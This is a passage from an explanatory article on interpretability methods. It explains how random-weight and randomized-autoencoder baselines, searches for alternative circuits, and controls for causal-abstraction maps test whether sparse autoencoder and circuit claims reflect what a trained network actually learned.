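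The reconstruction results were similar. The random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control in both explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces) and cosine similarity. The versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than the version at initialization did, probably because redrawing preserved the scale of the trained weights. A third measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activations. It is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text badly even without the replacement.

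The description score also missed differences between autoencoders. One autoencoder trained on the one-billion-parameter model was much smaller, with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar description scores.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title summarizes the paper better because it limits the conclusion to the metrics. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained transformer than in a random one.

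### What the random transformers preserve

Descriptions of latents in a random transformer can be accurate. In the largest model at initialization, one latent was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A description that mentions the word should score well because the latent does detect it, but the latent doesn't distinguish between the word's meanings.

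Random layers can preserve this kind of structure because they treat the same input the same way each time. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $R$ gives

$$Rx=(RD)z.$$

The features in $z$ are the same as before except for their directions, so an autoencoder may find them just as easily after the random layer, even though that layer is untrained.

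This is a good defence of the autoencoder, which found features that exist in the text and described the little that the random network was computing. But the defence does not support the claim that a high score shows the transformer has learned interesting concepts. A researcher could use the latents from a random transformer to catalogue features of the text, but not to find out what training added.

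Some of the structure may also come from the random network itself. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs with sparser latents than the inputs required. The same happened when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no structure from text. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations and left open which matters more.

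### Measuring how abstract a latent is

To find differences that the averages missed, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens (words or parts of words) activate each latent. They took the texts that activated the latent most, added up its activation on each token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. Hedström and colleagues used the same entropy formula for the scores of a saliency map.

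A latent that is active only on the token "small" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to many tokens has a high entropy. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to broader concepts. Entropy was usually lower in the random versions and didn't rise in the same way.

High entropy isn't enough to identify an abstract latent, because latents in the control also had consistently high entropy but responded to many unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted each latent's entropy against its description score for the largest model. Random transformers mainly had latents that were easy to describe because they responded to one token. Only the trained transformer also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Comparing average description scores would not have revealed this difference.

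The measure can also be misleading for individual latents. A latent that was active on "trainers" only when the word meant people would have an entropy of zero, even though it has to use the context. A latent that responded equally to "Security" and "security" would have an entropy of 0.69 if these were separate tokens, even though it isn't very abstract. For latents like the first, a better test would compare their activation on the same word in sentences where it has different meanings.

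Other studies have found clearer differences even with the usual metrics. Heap and colleagues cite one where description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that the chess result differs because useful concepts in chess needn't be rare in the way many words are. Whether a metric passes the control therefore depends on the data and the model, so repeating the control is safer than relying on someone else's result.

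### Random directions in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained transformer unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Their control tests whether the autoencoder needs to learn its directions or activation patterns to get good scores. It can't show whether the transformer learned anything, because all the autoencoders receive activations from a trained transformer.

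The first test used artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible feature directions. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, which is probably more realistic, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

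For real activations, where nobody knows the right features, Korznikov and colleagues introduced three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a latent is active stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

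They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without affecting its other attributes.

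| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each metric. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoders on every metric. Across all models and layers, fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 of 30 and better editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs of each, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the methods are equally good.

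Some of the ties in causal editing are also uninformative. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and predicted concepts at chance, but scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. These results suggest that the editing test hardly worked on those layers. The tie on layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because both scores were well above 0.5.

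### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it can learn more than its name suggests. If $r$ is a direction's random starting value, the direction can become

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so $u$ can point almost exactly along that feature. The latent's direction can then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions typically have one of about 0.02.

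Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but not a similarity of 0.6. They also tried stricter limits, including a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting value, which still allows a direction to have a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, the probing score to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. These scores are still fairly high, but this baseline isn't random either.

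The frozen decoder tests the directions more strictly, although the version in the table used random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. With completely random directions, explained variance was only 0.430, but probing still reached 0.669. This makes sense because probing depends on when latents are active, which this baseline learns.

Description scores averaged 0.90 for fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, but both had learned when to activate their latents. The frozen encoder is the better control here because its activation patterns come from random projections, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Learning the activation patterns therefore seems to matter quite a lot, though some random projections of a trained transformer's activations are interpretable.

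Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticizing the evaluation, not sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new autoencoder, using several random seeds, and examining the gap between the autoencoder and the baselines separately for each metric. A metric on which a baseline does well can still help detect a badly trained autoencoder, but a high score on it is not evidence that the learned directions are correct.

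Freezing the autoencoder and randomizing the transformer, as Heap and colleagues did, test different things, and the two controls can be combined. Applying an ordinary and a frozen autoencoder to both a trained and a random transformer gives four combinations. If the score falls only when the transformer is random, it depends on what the transformer learned but not on the autoencoder's directions. If it falls only when the autoencoder is frozen, it depends on those directions, but they may describe structure that was already in the text.

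### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, that reproduces a particular behaviour. After finding one, researchers try to work out what each of its units computes. They often write about "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

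Part of the freedom comes from choosing which units to keep, and part from deciding what their activations mean. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Both readings correctly describe when the activation exceeds the threshold, but they can lead to different accounts of how the network reaches its answer.

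As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

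All these networks had learned their tasks, so a comparison with random weights wouldn't help choose between the explanations. An analyst could show that the XOR circuits depend on training and still have 45,543 interpretations left. To rule some of them out, the analyst would have to change the activations of inner units, as in the earlier example with two units that copy the input.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. If two circuits both allow an engineer to prevent an error, it may not matter which one is right unless the engineer also claims that the network computes AND in a particular unit. Méloux and colleagues also caution that their networks are very small and that the problem may be different in language models, though someone would have to show that it disappears.

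Another useful check is to repeat the analysis on other trained networks. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at one point in its training. A circuit that also appears in networks trained from different random initializations is less likely to be an accident of one set of weights, although each network could still have several valid interpretations.

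### Mapping an algorithm onto a random network

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

For example, a sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to", so that the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the name before "gave" is the first or the second. To test it, the researcher runs the network on another sentence in which the first name comes before "gave", and copies the part of the activations that supposedly contains the variable into the run on the original sentence. The algorithm then predicts "Kristi". The interchange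 intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

This test measures what the network does with the information, so it seems stronger than a probe. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the map can take any reversible form, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, that the later layers can produce every output from some activation, and that the order of the network's layers allows for the algorithm's steps.

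The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies each input from its activation and assigns the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it outputs an activation that makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The network doesn't need to compute the variable because the map already does.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover most random networks. The evidence about those comes from experiments. In one, the task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a sufficiently complex map, a small random network had an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

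The result was even clearer on the task with names, where Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Maps made from small reversible neural networks reached almost perfect accuracy on random versions of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, even though neither had learned the task.

By contrast, maps that could only rotate or reflect the activations came close to perfect accuracy on the largest model only after full training. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Such a linear map has much less freedom to solve the task itself, but its accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so it still has some.

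Even with complex maps, some results were poor. For an alternative algorithm in the vector task, which stored a copy of the first vector, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small, but it shows that what is possible in theory may be hard to learn. In another experiment, the maps had low accuracy on names that weren't in their training data, which suggests that they had learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

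Testing on new names and running the same search on random networks are therefore good controls. Another is to train the map on random outputs, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024.

Allowing only linear maps would prevent many of these problems, but it could miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes store variables this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions an example in small networks that learned to repeat sequences and a disputed one in a model trained on the board game Othello, but states that nobody had yet found one in a pretrained large language model. A linear map is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models. If only a more complex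 map works, the researcher should show that it works much better on the trained network than on random ones, including on new inputs.

### Matching the control to the claim

The table lists the most useful control for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Control | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe found the property instead of memorizing it | Random labels for the same words | The probe learns the random labels about as well |
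| The network learned to represent the property | Random weights | The same kind of probe does as well on random copies |
| The latents show concepts that a transformer learned | Random weights, with a new autoencoder for each copy | The random copies have equally abstract latents |
| The autoencoder found meaningful directions | A random dictionary of directions | The random directions score as well |
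| The network implements an algorithm | Random weights, random outputs and new inputs, with the same kind of map | The map does as well on random networks or outputs, or fails on new inputs |
| A circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour | A search for other circuits and interpretations | Another one fits equally well |

If a claim is about the whole model, the embeddings have to be random too.

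These controls take more computation than a weight randomization test for saliency maps, because the method must be retrained each time. Training a probe may take only minutes, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each autoencoder. Comparing a trained transformer with 19 random ones, the minimum for a p-value of 0.05, would take about 228 more hours for a single layer of a model that size. That may be why Heap and colleagues repeated their main comparison with five random seeds only on the smallest Pythia model.
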